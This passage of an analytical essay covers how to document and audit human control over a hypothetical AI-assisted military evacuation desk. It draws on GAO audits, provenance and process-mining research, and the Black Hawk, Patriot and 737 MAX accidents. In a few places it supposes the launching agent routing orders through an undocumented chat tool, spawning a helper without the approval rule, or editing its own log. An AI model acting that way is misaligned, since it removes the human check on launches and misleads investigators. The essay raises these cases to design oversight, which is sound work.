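| Errors caught | Share of planted errors that P3 rejects | Below the level the commander accepted |
| False alarms | Share of sound proposals that P3 rejects | Casualties waiting for no good reason |
| Time to stop | Delay between a rejection and M5 holding the order | Long enough for the aircraft to leave |

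The override rate is easy to collect, but people can easily misinterpret it. If one proposal in fifty is wrong, a perfect launch authority would approve 98 per cent of them, but someone who never reads the proposals might approve the same share. Green notes that some official guidance treats a decision as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. Setting a target for overrides would be a bad response, because P3 could meet it by rejecting good flights.

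Planted errors can distinguish a careful officer from a careless one. The trainer inserts a proposal with a known fault and records whether P3 rejects it. The test must also include sound proposals, because an officer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. The faults should resemble real ones, including some that start with a misheard call, so that the trial shows which errors P3 cannot detect.

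As with the test of M3, a small trial gives only a rough answer. If P3 would catch 60 per cent of errors in the long run, a trial with twenty planted errors will usually produce a score between eight and sixteen, or 40 to 80 per cent. With a hundred, the usual range is 50 to 70 per cent. The headquarters could reach a hundred by planting errors over several months, which would also show whether P3 does worse at the end of a shift.

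A planted error must never launch an aircraft. In Anthropic's test, only the text on the screen was dangerous, so approving it did no harm. To make its own tests as safe, the desk would need to block test cases between P3 and M5. Test proposals also take P3's attention away from real casualties, so the headquarters should run most of them in exercises that copy the pace of a busy night, and only a few on quiet live shifts. Officers may be more alert in an exercise, which would somewhat inflate the score.

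Asking officers how confident they are would be a poor substitute for a test, because confidence hardly differed between the defects programmers caught and those they missed. Dissanayake and colleagues did find some value in asking people how thoroughly they had checked, when they compared each answer with that person's usual rating. P3's supervisor could treat an unusually low rating as a reason to review the shift, but not as proof that anything went wrong.

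The headquarters cannot tell from the logs alone whether officers feel free to reject a flight. An officer who expects trouble for rejecting may avoid looking too closely, and the system will record a quick approval. The headquarters should ask officers anonymously whether they have ever approved a doubtful flight under pressure, and check what happened to the careers of those who rejected the most flights. If planted errors show that P3 notices most faults in exercises but rejects few of them on live shifts, more training in reading M4's proposals is unlikely to help. The commander would need to find out what P3 expects to happen after a rejection.

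## Keeping the documents true to the running system

Suppose P3 does well in every trial in March, and the headquarters files the results with its views, decision records and matrix. By June the desk could have changed so much that these documents no longer describe it, even if they were all correct when the architect signed them.

Some of the changes will be deliberate, such as retraining M3. Someone may also move the boundary between low and medium urgency, which could send twice as many casualties to the queue without altering any box or arrow. Or the headquarters may cut the night watch officer to save a post. P2's swim lane would still contain "check form", but at night every form would go to M3 unchecked.

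Agents can also change the process without anyone deciding they should. M5 might send an order through a chat tool that isn't in the diagrams if its usual link to the aircraft fails, and the ground crew could then start the engines before P4 has seen the order. Or M5 might start a second agent to chase late replies, and that agent might not have the rule about waiting for P3.

### A new rule for the night shift

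Changes made for a good reason are the hardest to resist. P3 has no deputy at night, so proposals lapse whenever P3 leaves the room. After several casualties have had to wait because of this, the commander orders that between 22:00 and 06:00 M5 may send M4's proposal to the aircraft as an order, without going through P3. P4 can still refuse to fly. An engineer changes one setting, and the rule takes effect that evening.

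The architect has much more to do.

| Document | What must change |
|---|---|
| P3's decision record | It now covers only 06:00 to 22:00 |
| A new decision record | The commander's choice to let M5 launch at night |
| OV-5b (activities) | A night branch that skips "approve launch" |
| OV-6a (rules) | "No aircraft leaves without P3's approval" is false at night |
| OV-6b (states of the proposal) | At night a proposal becomes an order at once and cannot lapse |
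| OV-6c and SV-10c (sequences of events) | A separate trace for a night launch |
| SV-10a and SV-10b (M5's rules and states) | A way past "awaiting approval" that depends on the time |
| Human views | P3 loses a night duty, and P4 has more to check |
| Boundary contracts | A new one for M4's proposals, which now reach M5 with no person in between |

A reviewer who compared the old and new versions of SV-5a, the table of activities against system functions, would find no difference, because the row for "approve launch" was empty before the rule and is still empty.

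In the decision matrix, the row for take-off (A1) has to split in two.

| Cell | By day | At night |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | M1 to M5 | The same |
| Who can stop or change it | P2, P3 and P4 | P2 and P4 |
| Source of authority | Commander's order for P3; standing orders for P2 and P4 | Standing orders for P2 and P4 |
| Default on silence | The proposal lapses without P3; the aircraft stays down without P4 | The aircraft stays down without P4 |
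| Log | P3's answer and P4's acceptance | P4's acceptance only |
| Owner | Headquarters commander | The same |

The graph gains an arrow from M4 to M5 that bypasses P3. The desk still passes the test for take-off, because P4 is between M5 and A1. A headquarters that only reran the test would conclude that nothing important had changed, although only one person, instead of two, can now catch a mistake by M4.

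P4 may not know this. The order looks the same at 03:00 as it does at noon, and an aircraft commander who is used to P3 checking the weather may assume that P3 has checked it. The order itself should state that nobody has approved the flight, because updating the documents would not correct that assumption.

### What auditors found at the Pentagon

Updating the documents is tedious, and a headquarters will probably keep doing it only if people use them to make decisions. The best evidence on whether they do comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress and has spent years examining the Pentagon's *business enterprise architecture*. This architecture describes the processes, data and rules behind functions such as pay, travel and logistics across the department. By law, a large business system may not go into development unless an official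 determines that it complies with the architecture or will do so, and officials must certify it again every year. The GAO examined office systems rather than command posts, so its findings apply to the evacuation desk only by analogy.

The latest audit, GAO's *DOD Systems Modernization* (2026), covers the Defense Travel System, which the department uses to book and pay for trips. The department had certified that the system complied with the architecture, but its documents contained neither the steps it had taken to achieve compliance nor its reasons for thinking it had. Officials said they kept the information in a department-wide spreadsheet that they could not easily break down by system. GAO found that nobody could show that the travel system followed the rules, though it did not find that the system broke them. It also found that no guidance in the department fully described how a decision-maker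 should check compliance.

GAO's *DOD Business Systems Modernization* (2015) surveyed all 24 managers of the military departments' business system portfolios. Half said the Defense Department's architecture was effective in helping the department comply with the law, but only 13 per cent said it was effective in constraining what systems people built. One manager described it as a stand-alone effort that did not drive portfolio management. GAO recommended that the department use the survey results to make improvements, and the recommendation was still open in January 2025.

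GAO's *Financial Management* (2023) warned that certification risked becoming a "check the box" exercise. It also described records that contradicted each other. The compliance data for 71 business systems indicated that a requirement about financial audits did not apply, but a separate database indicated that at least 58 of them were relevant to the audit.

People did sometimes use the architecture to make decisions. Officials told GAO in 2015 that the department had turned down two proposed systems partly because architecture reviews showed that existing systems could already do the work. One manager credited the architecture with the retirement of 48 systems, which saved $11.5 million. But the first example comes from the office in charge of the architecture, and the survey suggests that such cases were unusual. On the whole, the department seems to have produced the architecture for compliance,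 and then had trouble proving that it complied.

The Department of War's latest guidance, the *DoW Business Enterprise Architecture Guidebook* (2026), was issued three months after the most recent audit and accepts much of this criticism. It describes the architecture as "not a compliance exercise" and proposes to judge it by how often it informs real decisions, which is the right test. Its examples show how officials are supposed to use the architecture, but not what happened when they did. The commander could apply the same test at the desk by noting each time a view or the matrix changed a decision. The night rule would be a good first case, since anyone who had looked at the matrix beforehand would have seen that P4 was about to become the only check on M4.

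### Records of what happened

An architecture view shows how the desk should work. To find out how it does work, the headquarters needs *provenance*, a record of the people, things and activities that produced a result. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published a general format for such records, called PROV. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines three basic types:

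- an *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as M4's proposal
- an *activity* happens over time and uses or produces entities, such as sending the order
- an *agent* bears some form of responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity

PROV's relations are in the past tense. The order "was generated by" the sending, which "was associated with" M5. A PROV record can also show that one agent acted on behalf of another, and the agent that delegated the work keeps some responsibility for the outcome. For a night launch, M5 would have acted on behalf of the headquarters commander. The record can also include a *plan*, the steps the agent intended to follow. If the plan is the night rule, a simple program could find a launch at 21:40 that went ahead without P3.

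A PROV agent can be software, so M5 can have "responsibility" in PROV but not in UAF. The headquarters should read "responsibility" in PROV as involvement, and record accountability in the matrix.

PROV is older than today's AI agents and has no standard place for a prompt or a model's reply. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds these, along with the tools an agent used and details of the model, such as its name, provider and settings. The extension is meant for any workflow that includes AI agents. The test case is a workflow that Oak Ridge National Laboratory is developing for a metal 3D printer, in which an AI agent would choose the control settings for each layer. One bad choice could affect every later layer, so an engineer would need to trace a fault back to its origin and forward to everything it affected.

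An investigator at the desk would want to do the same with the casualty who was "not breathing well", tracing the delay back through M3's rating, the form and the transcript to the medic's call. The trace can't go back past a step that nobody stored, so the investigator would find the missing word only if the desk had kept the recording.

Souza and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary. It shows that the system can answer questions like these on a workflow that imitates the printer's, but it does not measure how many real faults engineers found. The extension also focuses on what AI agents do, so for P2, P3 and P4 the headquarters would need to add something like PROV-DfA, an earlier extension that covers the actions of people who steer a process.

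A complete record must also stay intact until the inquiry. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, reviewed 71 works on tracing AI agents and found little reporting of records that reveal tampering. They chose the works by following citations from a starting set, so they may have missed some. Even so, M5 should not be able to edit the log of its own orders, and this precaution takes little effort.

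### Rebuilding the process from its logs

Provenance explains one launch. To see what usually happens, analysts use *process mining*, which reconstructs a process from an event log, a collection of cases that each consist of events in order. At the desk, each evacuation would be a case. These three cases are invented.

| Case | Events after M4's proposal |
|---|---|
| 101 | P3 approves; M5 sends the order; P4 accepts |
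| 102 | M5 sends the order; P4 accepts |
| 103 | M5 sends the order; P4 accepts; P3 approves |

Case 101 matches the original process. Case 102 is allowed at night but a breach by day. Case 103 is the shift that launches first and gets approval afterwards. Cases 101 and 103 both contain one approval and one launch, so they differ only in the order of events, which a monthly count of approvals would not show.

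Comparing a log with the documented process in this way is called *conformance checking*. It shows where the two differ, but not whether the practice or the documented process is at fault. If cases like 103 are common, P3 may be careless, or the official process may be too slow for a bleeding casualty. The log also omits anything people do outside the system. P3 might have approved case 103 by telephone before M5 sent anything, and entered the approval later.

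Agents make the log harder to read because they do much of their work in ordinary language. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes a tool in which a language model reads the conversations, writes a list of labels such as "request confirmation", and attaches one to each turn. If the model mislabelled M5's messages, the reconstructed process could show an approval that never happened. For anything as important as P3's answer, the desk should log a fixed code and not rely on a model to interpret the text.

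Process mining has mostly been used to analyse past events. *From Event Logs to Governed Action* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes using it to guide what happens next. At the desk, that could mean holding M5's next order and alerting the commander as soon as a daytime launch goes ahead without P3. The paper sets out a research agenda and has no results yet. Because a false alarm that grounded an aircraft would delay help to a casualty, it would be safer to start with the alert alone, without the hold.

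### Linking the evidence

These checks are much easier if a computer can read the architecture. Someone has to check a drawing of the desk in a slide presentation by eye. If the architect stores the same posts, models and arrows as data, a program can compare them every night with the connections the software used and list any that are missing from the architecture. M5's chat tool would appear on the list the next morning.

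The Department of War is trying this on a large scale. Its guidebook describes a central repository that holds the links between processes, rules and systems, and a data platform that combines those links with the department's inventory of systems. If it works, officials should be able to look up one system's compliance directly, which was hard to do with the spreadsheet behind the travel system.

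Engineers are starting to think about evidence for AI in a similar way. "From Models to Systems", an article in the June 2026 issue of INCOSE's magazine *INSIGHT*, is about how the testing and evaluation of AI is changing between 2020 and 2030. The issue's cover diagram shows assurance becoming continuous, with verification and monitoring continuing while a system is in use.

For the desk, a model card for M3 would give only its test results. Linked evidence would connect M3's version number to the tests that included M1 and M2, the contract for its output, the decision record for the urgency boundary, and the provenance of the cases it has rated since. When the supplier changed M3, every item that depended on the old version would be marked as out of date. The card would still be useful as one entry among several. Somebody would have to maintain the links, and a broken link that people trusted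 could be worse than no link.

Linking cannot show that a person used their judgment. A log can prove that someone clicked "approve" under P3's login at 03:14, but not that the person was P3 or that they weighed the threat report. Wang and colleagues similarly distinguish what influenced a decision from what justified it, since a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it. The headquarters still needs its trials with planted errors to find out whether P3 really checks the proposals.

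### When to reopen a decision record

The Department of War's guidebook has a seven-step procedure for changing the architecture, from identifying the change to telling everyone affected, and a yearly refresh. A yearly refresh alone would be too slow for the desk, where M3 may change every three months and the night rule took one evening. The headquarters needs a rule that it can apply to each change as it comes up:

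**Reopen a decision record before any change that would alter one of its entries, or that would give a model a new route to a consequential action.**

| Change | Reopen? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| M1 moves to a new server, with the same version and speed | No | No entry changes |
| The supplier retrains M4 | Yes | P3 will see different proposals |
| P2 has to check twice as many forms | Yes | P2 has less time for each |
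| The urgency boundary moves | Yes | Different casualties will wait |
| M5 gets access to a chat tool | Yes | Orders could take a new route |
| M5 may launch without P3 at night | Yes | The role, the options and the default all change |

A reopened record does not always need rewriting. If a retrained M4 passes the same tests as the old one, the owner may need only a few minutes to confirm that the entries still hold. The night rule would take longer, because the commander would have to explain why the lack of a deputy justified removing the approval rather than appointing a deputy.

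The software could help enforce the rule by rejecting any change to M5's "awaiting approval" setting that lacks the number of a newly signed record. The commander could override this in an emergency, but the change should expire after three days unless someone has completed the record by then.

Some changes never come up for approval because nobody proposes them. For example, P3 may start approving after take-off, or M5 may find the chat tool on its own. A mismatch between the logs and the record should therefore also reopen the record, and the owner must then correct either the document or the practice.

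## Accidents in which the documents misplaced human control

The night rule changes the desk, so the desk's documents become wrong. Documents can also be wrong about people's control when someone signs them, and an organisation may discover this only after an accident. Official investigators have found such errors in three cases. American fighters shot down two American helicopters over Iraq in 1994, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, and two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019.

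None of these accidents involved a composite AI system. The software followed rules that engineers had written, and in the 1994 accident people made all the important decisions. The cases are good evidence about how organisations describe a person's power to intervene, but not about how AI models fail.

### The moral crumple zone

In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish used the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, although that person had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, blaming the nearest human operator protects the reputation of the system. Elish developed the idea from other accidents, including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, so these three cases are a reasonable test of it.

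A person is a crumple zone only if they had little real control and took more of the blame than that control justified. Without the first condition, any operator who got into trouble for a bad mistake could claim to be one.

### Two Black Hawks over northern Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, a US-led coalition banned Iraqi aircraft from northern Iraq to protect Kurdish refugees. On 14 April 1994, two US Army Black Hawk helicopters were carrying coalition officers and Kurdish representatives through this no-fly zone. The pilots of two US Air Force F-15s searching the zone for hostile aircraft mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters and shot both down, killing all 26 people on board. An AWACS, a large radar aircraft whose crew directs other aircraft, was supposed to prevent such mistakes.

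GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) reviews the Air Force's investigation. The rules for all aircrews were in a two-volume document called the Airspace Control Order. Under this order, the Airborne Command Element, a single officer on the AWACS, could stop fighters from engaging an unknown aircraft. Pilots had to report any interception of an unidentified aircraft to this officer as soon as possible. Officials told GAO they had designed the order to slow a possible engagement while headquarters checked the facts.

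The documents therefore gave the officer a veto, but there was hardly any time to use it. The F-15 pilots discussed the interception with an AWACS controller and did not contact the officer directly. The officer knew about the interception but suspected an Iraqi trap and was still working out a plan. The officer testified that the pilots did not seem committed to an attack when they went in to identify the helicopters, and that their speed came as a surprise. By the pilots' accounts, the lead pilot looked at the helicopters for three or four seconds and the second pilot for two or three.

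It is unclear what kind of veto the officer had. GAO describes a power to stop an engagement, whereas Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, say that the lead pilot should have waited for the officer to approve the release of missiles. If the pilots needed approval, the officer's hesitation would have prevented them from firing, but if the officer could only override them, it let them fire. Some pilots believed that they could decide for themselves when a threat was imminent, though a slow, low-flying helicopter posed little threat to an F-15.

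Another safeguard existed mainly on paper. The AWACS crew was new to working together, so experienced staff flew with them as a "shadow crew" to answer questions and point out local practice. Leveson and colleagues report that one of these experts was on a break in the galley and another had gone to the rest area to read and nap.

The Air Force's accident board then made the record worse by reporting as fact that the command officer "had no decision-making authority". The board took this from a commander who had left the operation several days before the shootdown. It also had the Airspace Control Order and testimony from people who knew the daily operations better, and both contradicted him. A reader of the official report would have concluded that nobody on the AWACS had the authority to stop the attack.

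### How a control-structure diagram differs from a command chart

A command chart shows who may give orders to whom. A chart of the operation in Iraq would have looked complete, with the Army helicopters under one headquarters, the Air Force fighters under another, and a single commander above both.

Leveson and colleagues draw a *control-structure diagram*, which shows the same levels of command, from the Joint Chiefs of Staff down to the aircraft, and the channels through which people communicate. The diagram is part of STAMP, an accident model that Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed. In STAMP, an accident happens because people and equipment failed to enforce a safety constraint, such as the rule that nobody may fire on a friendly aircraft. Leveson wants such models to help engineers learn about all the factors in an accident, including organisational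 ones, and not just to assign blame.

For each level of the diagram, the analyst works out:

- which constraint the people there must enforce
- what orders they can give, and whether the orders can arrive in time
- what *feedback* they receive about the results
- what they believe about the thing they control

The last item, which Leveson and colleagues call a mental model, explains much of the shootdown. Several people had the authority they needed but were wrong about the situation.

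| Person | What they believed | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Commander of the whole operation | All fighter squadrons received the helicopters' flight schedules | The F-16 pilots received them and the F-15 pilots did not |
| Command officer on the AWACS | The pilots would ask for guidance before attacking | They fired without asking |
| AWACS controller in charge of the helicopters | The Black Hawks were near the edge of the zone | They were deep inside it |
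| Lead F-15 pilot | There were no friendly helicopters in the zone | There were two |

The commander had tried to stay informed by flying as a passenger on the Army helicopters and attending briefings as an F-16 pilot. Those briefings included the helicopter schedules, but only because the leader of that F-16 squadron had made a special effort to get them. The accurate feedback from this squadron therefore misled the commander about the others. A command chart cannot show this kind of error because it has no way to represent the feedback a commander receives.

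The diagram can also show where two chains of command are not connected. After the mission changed in September 1991, the coalition abolished the post that coordinated the Army and Air Force headquarters, and did not replace it or update the operations plan. Controllers on the AWACS were supposed to hand aircraft over to a colleague at the boundary of the no-fly zone, but they had stopped doing this for helicopters, which usually stayed close to the boundary. The colleague responsible for the zone therefore did not know that the Black Hawks were in it.

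Leveson and colleagues drew their diagram after the accident, using years of testimony. An analyst relying on the operations plan in 1993 would probably have drawn the missing coordination post as if someone still filled it. The case shows that the method can organise an explanation, but not that it would have prevented the shootdown. *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson's book on STAMP, devotes a chapter to a friendly fire accident and also covers how to build safety into a design.

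For the evacuation desk, a control-structure diagram would add feedback from an action to the person who could have prevented it. The graph test lacks this because it only follows model outputs forwards to the actions they cause. If a senior medical officer sets the boundary for low urgency, the diagram needs an arrow from the queue back to that officer for reports of how long casualties waited and what happened to them. At present nobody receives such reports, so the officer could move the boundary at any time but would have no reason to.

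### Who took the blame for the helicopters

The Air Force investigated 14 officers. A court-martial tried one of them, the senior director on the AWACS, and acquitted him. Ten others received letters of reprimand, admonition or counselling. After a congressional hearing in 1995, the Air Force's chief of staff issued further critical letters to seven officers, including two generals. He also barred the two F-15 pilots from flying duties for three years and three of the AWACS officers from controlling aircraft for at least three years.

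The F-15 pilots do not fit the idea of a moral crumple zone very well. They had been misinformed about who was in the no-fly zone, but they controlled their own weapons and had no need to hurry. According to the operation's mission director, the fighters could have returned to Turkish airspace, refuelled and still caught the helicopters before they left the no-fly zone. The second pilot later told GAO that they should have made another pass.

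The dead Black Hawk pilots are a better example. The president of the accident board concluded that they had used the wrong electronic identification code and that the F-15s had therefore received no friendly response. The code was wrong, but an Air Force analysis found that the F-15s should have received a response anyway, given how the F-15 pilots said they had set their equipment. The AWACS was receiving friendly signals from the helicopters at the same time. Other Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they routinely used that code in the zone and that nobody had corrected them. The helicopter crews were also on a different radio frequency, so they could not hear the fighters.

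It is harder to judge whether the command officer deserved blame. According to the accident report, this officer had no authority, yet investigators charged the officer with dereliction of duty, and the officer received a letter of reprimand. The officer had the power to intervene, so some blame may have been fair. But a week earlier, another officer in the same post had needed several attempts to call F-15s off an Iraqi aircraft. An officer who knew about that could reasonably have doubted that a single call would work.

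An Air Force task force attributed the accident to two individual performance failures, one by the AWACS crew and one by the pilots. An official who knew the investigations well counted more than 130 mistakes. The task force's account is easier to act on, but it omits most of the problems that the Air Force and Army went on to address. They put helicopter flight times on the daily schedule, fitted the Black Hawks with radios that could reach the fighters, painted white stripes on their rotor blades, tightened the rules for attacking helicopters and retrained every AWACS crew. Most of these changes gave people better information, which suggests that the military did not believe individual performance was the whole problem.

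### The Patriot batteries in 2003

In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator overrides it. Hawley worked on the system as an engineering psychologist for more than 35 years, much of that time for the US Army. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that systems like Patriot had to operate under "positive human control", but nobody clearly defined the phrase. Developers and commanders could treat the requirement as met if there was "a warm body at the system's control station".

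The first shootdown, on the night of 22 March 2003, killed the two crew of a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The Patriot battery's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the operators saw a symbol indicating that such a missile was coming straight at them. They sent an electronic challenge and received no answer, because the Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about.

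The operators had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider air picture. They followed the rules of engagement, which allowed them to fire in self-defence. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the computer to reclassify it.

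Most of the decision was made before the Tornado appeared, when somebody programmed the computer with very broad criteria. These were based on anti-radiation missiles from all over the world rather than the ones Iraq was known to have, and the British board of inquiry thought they should have been much tighter. The people who wrote the criteria were in the same position as whoever fixed M3's urgency boundary.

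After this accident, commanders tried to add a human check. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. The check failed when interference between radars produced a false missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired at once. There was no enemy missile where the false track led, but the Patriot missile's own seeker detected a US Navy F-18, and the missile hit it, killing the pilot.

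The director had given an approval without knowing it. The missiles stayed on the ground by default while the launchers were on standby, but once the launchers were ready, one fired without further action. An architect could have drawn the director's step quite accurately as an approval, and a reader would still have missed the danger, because the director either did not know or did not remember what the order would do. A decision record for that post should describe the effect of each order in the mode the system is in.

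### Blame and reform after Patriot

The two shootdowns had different consequences for the people involved. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence by the Patriot crew in the Tornado case and that nobody was charged or disciplined. The crew had little control but did not take the blame, so they were not a moral crumple zone. The British board listed eight contributory factors, from the classification criteria to the planning of flight routes, without tracing them to particular people, so the case is closer to the problem of many hands.

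*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that a military investigation had traced the F-18 shootdown to operators at two Patriot batteries. Hawley adds that an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to stop the engagement after launch. The board's view has some merit, since operators can abort a Patriot missile in flight and the board thought they had enough evidence to do so. Hawley considers this hindsight. The crews did what the Army had trained them to do, and Hawley doubts they knew they were shooting at an aircraft. The director fits Elish's description well, because the Army had chosen the automatic mode, shortened the training and encouraged trust in the software. The dead pilot's father, himself a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the operators responsible.

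The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, gave more weight to faults in the system. A public summary of its classified report identifies three shortfalls. The equipment for telling friend from foe performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. The air-defence systems did not share a common picture. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but many friendly aircraft were flying over Iraq.

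Hawley counts eleven Patriot engagements in the campaign. Nine were against enemy missiles and two shot down friendly aircraft, so about 18 per cent of the engagements hit a friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights, which works out to one shootdown per 20,500 flights. When real targets are so rare, even a very small rate of false alarms can produce a large share of wrong shots. An operator who trains mostly on real attacks will get a poor sense of how often to doubt the machine.

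The Air Force's immediate response was to bar the batteries from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that there is often too little time to obtain authorisation against a ballistic missile, so the rule in effect removed Patriot from combat. The Army later increased oversight of engagement decisions and taught operators to question the system's classifications.

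The Defense Science Board wanted more operator involvement and control. Hawley agrees that operators must be able to question the system but doubts that giving them more responsibility is enough. People are poor at watching a reliable machine for hours and then taking over within seconds. If their training is inadequate, the result is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever the mode is called. In 2017 Hawley wrote that training was still not much longer and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. The Board's remedy depends on operators having time and expertise, and by Hawley's account the Army had not given them enough of either.

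### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Ejere, Ethiopia, on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both accidents, a false sensor reading triggered MCAS, flight-control software that pushes the nose down when the aircraft appears to be pointing too high. The software activated repeatedly, and the pilots lost control.

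The documents in these accidents are safety assessments, in which a manufacturer works out how dangerous each possible failure would be. If engineers expect the pilots to recognise a failure and correct it quickly, they can rate it as less serious, and a less serious failure needs fewer technical safeguards. The assessment can thus rely on the pilots' reaction instead of another protection, such as a second sensor, which leaves the aircraft without either if the pilots don't react as expected.

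*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), examines that expectation. The NTSB investigates transport accidents in the United States and was taking part in both foreign inquiries. It found that the pilots' responses to the unintended MCAS activation did not match what Boeing had assumed when it designed the aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the 737 MAX, let manufacturers make such assumptions but gave no clear direction on how to account for several alarms at once.

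Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the nose down as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the false sensor reading that would have set off other warnings. In the accidents, several warnings went off at once, and the crews had to work out which problem to deal with first. In AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019), NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt says that the crews did not react as Boeing and the FAA had assumed.

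The Lion Air pilots also could not have known that MCAS was pushing the nose down, because Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual. The Ethiopian crew had some guidance, because Boeing and the FAA had issued instructions after the first crash on how to respond to the nose-down movement. However, written instructions prepare pilots far less well than practice in a simulator with the alarms sounding.

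Both crews had switches that could cut power to the motor that MCAS was using, so a diagram of the cockpit could have shown a working veto. This helps explain why the crews received some of the early blame. In April 2019 Boeing's chief executive suggested that the pilots had not completely followed the procedures. His response closely fits the moral crumple zone, especially for the Lion Air crew. But the blame later shifted away from the crews. According to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*, Sumwalt stressed that the NTSB's report did not analyse the pilots' actions. In 2021 Boeing admitted in an agreement with US prosecutors that two of its employees had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged one of the two, whom a jury later acquitted.

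The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported that the NTSB wanted Boeing to be required to improve its alerts, procedures or training wherever pilots might act differently from what the company had assumed, and other manufacturers of passenger aircraft to make similar checks. The NTSB also wanted better tools for testing these assumptions. Before the 737 MAX returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to activate only once per event, and the FAA required simulator training. Besides correcting the assessment, the redesign made the aircraft less dependent on a quick human response.

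The headquarters would repeat Boeing's mistake at the evacuation desk if it accepted a less reliable planner because P3 checks every flight, and then tested P3 with one obvious fault at a time. A realistic trial would combine a wrong route with a late weather report, a radio call and three more proposals waiting.

### Which documents were at fault

The faulty documents were of several kinds, and few of them were diagrams.

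| Case | Document | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Black Hawks | Operations plan | Nobody updated it after the reorganisation |
| Black Hawks | Daily flight schedule | It gave no times for the helicopters, only "as required" |
| Black Hawks | Accident board's report | It denied the command officer's authority |
| Patriot | Requirement for positive human control | Nobody had clearly defined it |
| Patriot | Classification criteria and rules of engagement | They were too loose to protect a friendly aircraft |
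| 737 MAX | Safety assessments | They relied on a human response that realistic tests had not confirmed |

The table omits the Airspace Control Order because the order was right about the command officer. However, it wrongly left the Black Hawks off its list of older aircraft for which F-15 pilots had to switch to a simpler radio mode.

No known official investigation blames a DoDAF, MODAF or NAF view for an accident. Such a finding was nearly impossible in these cases, because the Black Hawk and Patriot shootdowns happened before the first version of DoDAF and the 737 MAX was a civilian aircraft. The Defense Science Board heard a briefing on "DoD Integrated Architectures" in December 2003, and the summary of its report says the "overall information architecture" for air defence was "simply not there". This referred to missing links between the systems themselves, not to faulty diagrams of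 them. The full report might say more, but it is classified.

The cases are therefore evidence about control documents in general. It is reasonable to apply them to architecture views, because a swim lane containing "approve launch", like the Airspace Control Order or a safety assessment, is a claim that a certain person can do a certain thing at a certain moment. Boeing's assumption about pilots would still have been wrong if it had been recorded using a formal metamodel. A metamodel might have helped in the Black Hawk case, because if the data had been entered correctly, a query for every unit without the helicopter schedule would have returned the F-15 squadron.

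A composite AI system could be harder to investigate in one respect. The British board could examine the criteria in Patriot's computer and conclude that they were too broad. M3 learned its boundary between low and medium urgency from past cases, so an inquiry may have no written rule to criticise, only test results and the decisions of the people who accepted them.

### What documents let investigators find

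Control documents can also help correct mistaken accounts of an accident, so these cases do not show that such documents mainly mislead. GAO could correct the accident board because the Airspace Control Order existed. The order showed that the command officer had the authority to stop the attack, and evidence that the F-15 pilots had read both volumes showed that they knew about the duty to report. Without the order, GAO would have had one commander's word against another's. The AWACS recordings similarly supported the Black Hawk crews by showing that their equipment was sending friendly signals.

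The 737 MAX assessments were useful for the same reason. Boeing had written down its assumptions, so the NTSB could compare them with what the crews did and recommend changes for other aircraft. Unwritten assumptions would have been harder to find and much easier to deny. Even a mistaken entry in a decision record, such as the two minutes P3 has for a three-minute check, is useful because a reviewer can catch it.

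Investigators established less where the records were incomplete. The Defense Science Board often had too little data to determine exactly why the Patriot shootdowns happened. In the Black Hawk case, the lead pilot forgot to switch on his cockpit recorder, and the pilots' accounts changed between the day of the shootdown and the formal investigation, when they faced possible criminal charges. An order also proves only that someone had authority, and GAO could not say whether the outcome would have changed if the pilots had contacted the command officer.

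The most telling gap concerned the incident a week earlier, in which F-15 pilots had at first ignored an order to break off. Afterwards, at a meeting, the director of air operations told the F-15 squadron's representative that the command officer's word was final. The accident board never learned of this instruction. GAO later did, but could not establish whether the second F-15 pilot, who also commanded the squadron, had attended the meeting. If the commander of the evacuation desk tells the officers by telephone that P4's refusal is final, someone should add this to P4's decision record that day, with the names of everyone who heard it.

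## Who decides in AI-assisted military targeting

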